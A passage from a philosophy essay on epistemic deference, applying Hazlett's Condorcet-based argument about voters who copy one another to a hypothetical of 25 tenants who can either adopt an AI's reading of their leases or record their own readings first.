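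Hazlett bases his general explanation on Condorcet's theorem, which depends on voters making largely independent mistakes. He argues that citizens in a democracy are in the same position as the hostages. Their beliefs affect how they vote, so elections become less reliable when citizens take their beliefs from one another. Christian List and Philip Pettit call voters who copy other voters "epistemic free-riders".

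The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose 25 tenants have identical leases. If they all adopt the AI's answer, they will be right 95% of the time. If each relies on her own reading instead, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 98% of the time. Yet each tenant is more likely to be right herself if she follows the AI. If the tenants lost skill and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only about 85% of the time, so the loss of skill can also harm the group.

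Hazlett limits his argument to voters who believe one another. He accepts David Estlund's point that voters may defer to someone who doesn't vote, such as an opinion leader, as long as they don't do so blindly. This means that voters who defer must be right more often than the advice they receive. Citizens who simply adopted an AI's answers would not meet this condition, because they would be right exactly as often as the AI.

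However, the group needs only the tenants' own readings, so each of the 25 could write down her answer before asking the AI, then believe the AI but still hand in what she wrote. If the AI were right, about 30% of the answers would contradict it, and if it were wrong, about 70% would. Someone who collected the answers could then tell whether the AI was probably right, unless the wording of the lease misled both the tenants and the AI. Similarly, if Elinor did the arithmetic and then learned that her neighbor was much better at it, she could believe his answer and still submit her own. Voting for an answer she thinks is probably wrong would be odd, but it might help the group.

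People asked for an opinion usually say what they believe. If someone asked the 25 tenants for their verdicts, they would all repeat the AI's answer, whether they were preemptionists or total-evidence theorists. Total-evidence theorists would be 98% confident in that answer if they had agreed with the AI and 89% if they hadn't, so anyone who knew this could work out from their credences what each had thought. Preemptionists would all be 95% confident, so their own readings would be lost unless they reported them separately.

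Reading the lease also takes time, and most of the benefit may go to the tenant's neighbors. If she has little at stake, she could rationally skip it for her own purposes. Hazlett accepts that other considerations, such as the effort it takes, can outweigh the value of independent belief. But he thinks poorly of people who shirk that effort for light entertainment when an election may be a matter of life and death for others.
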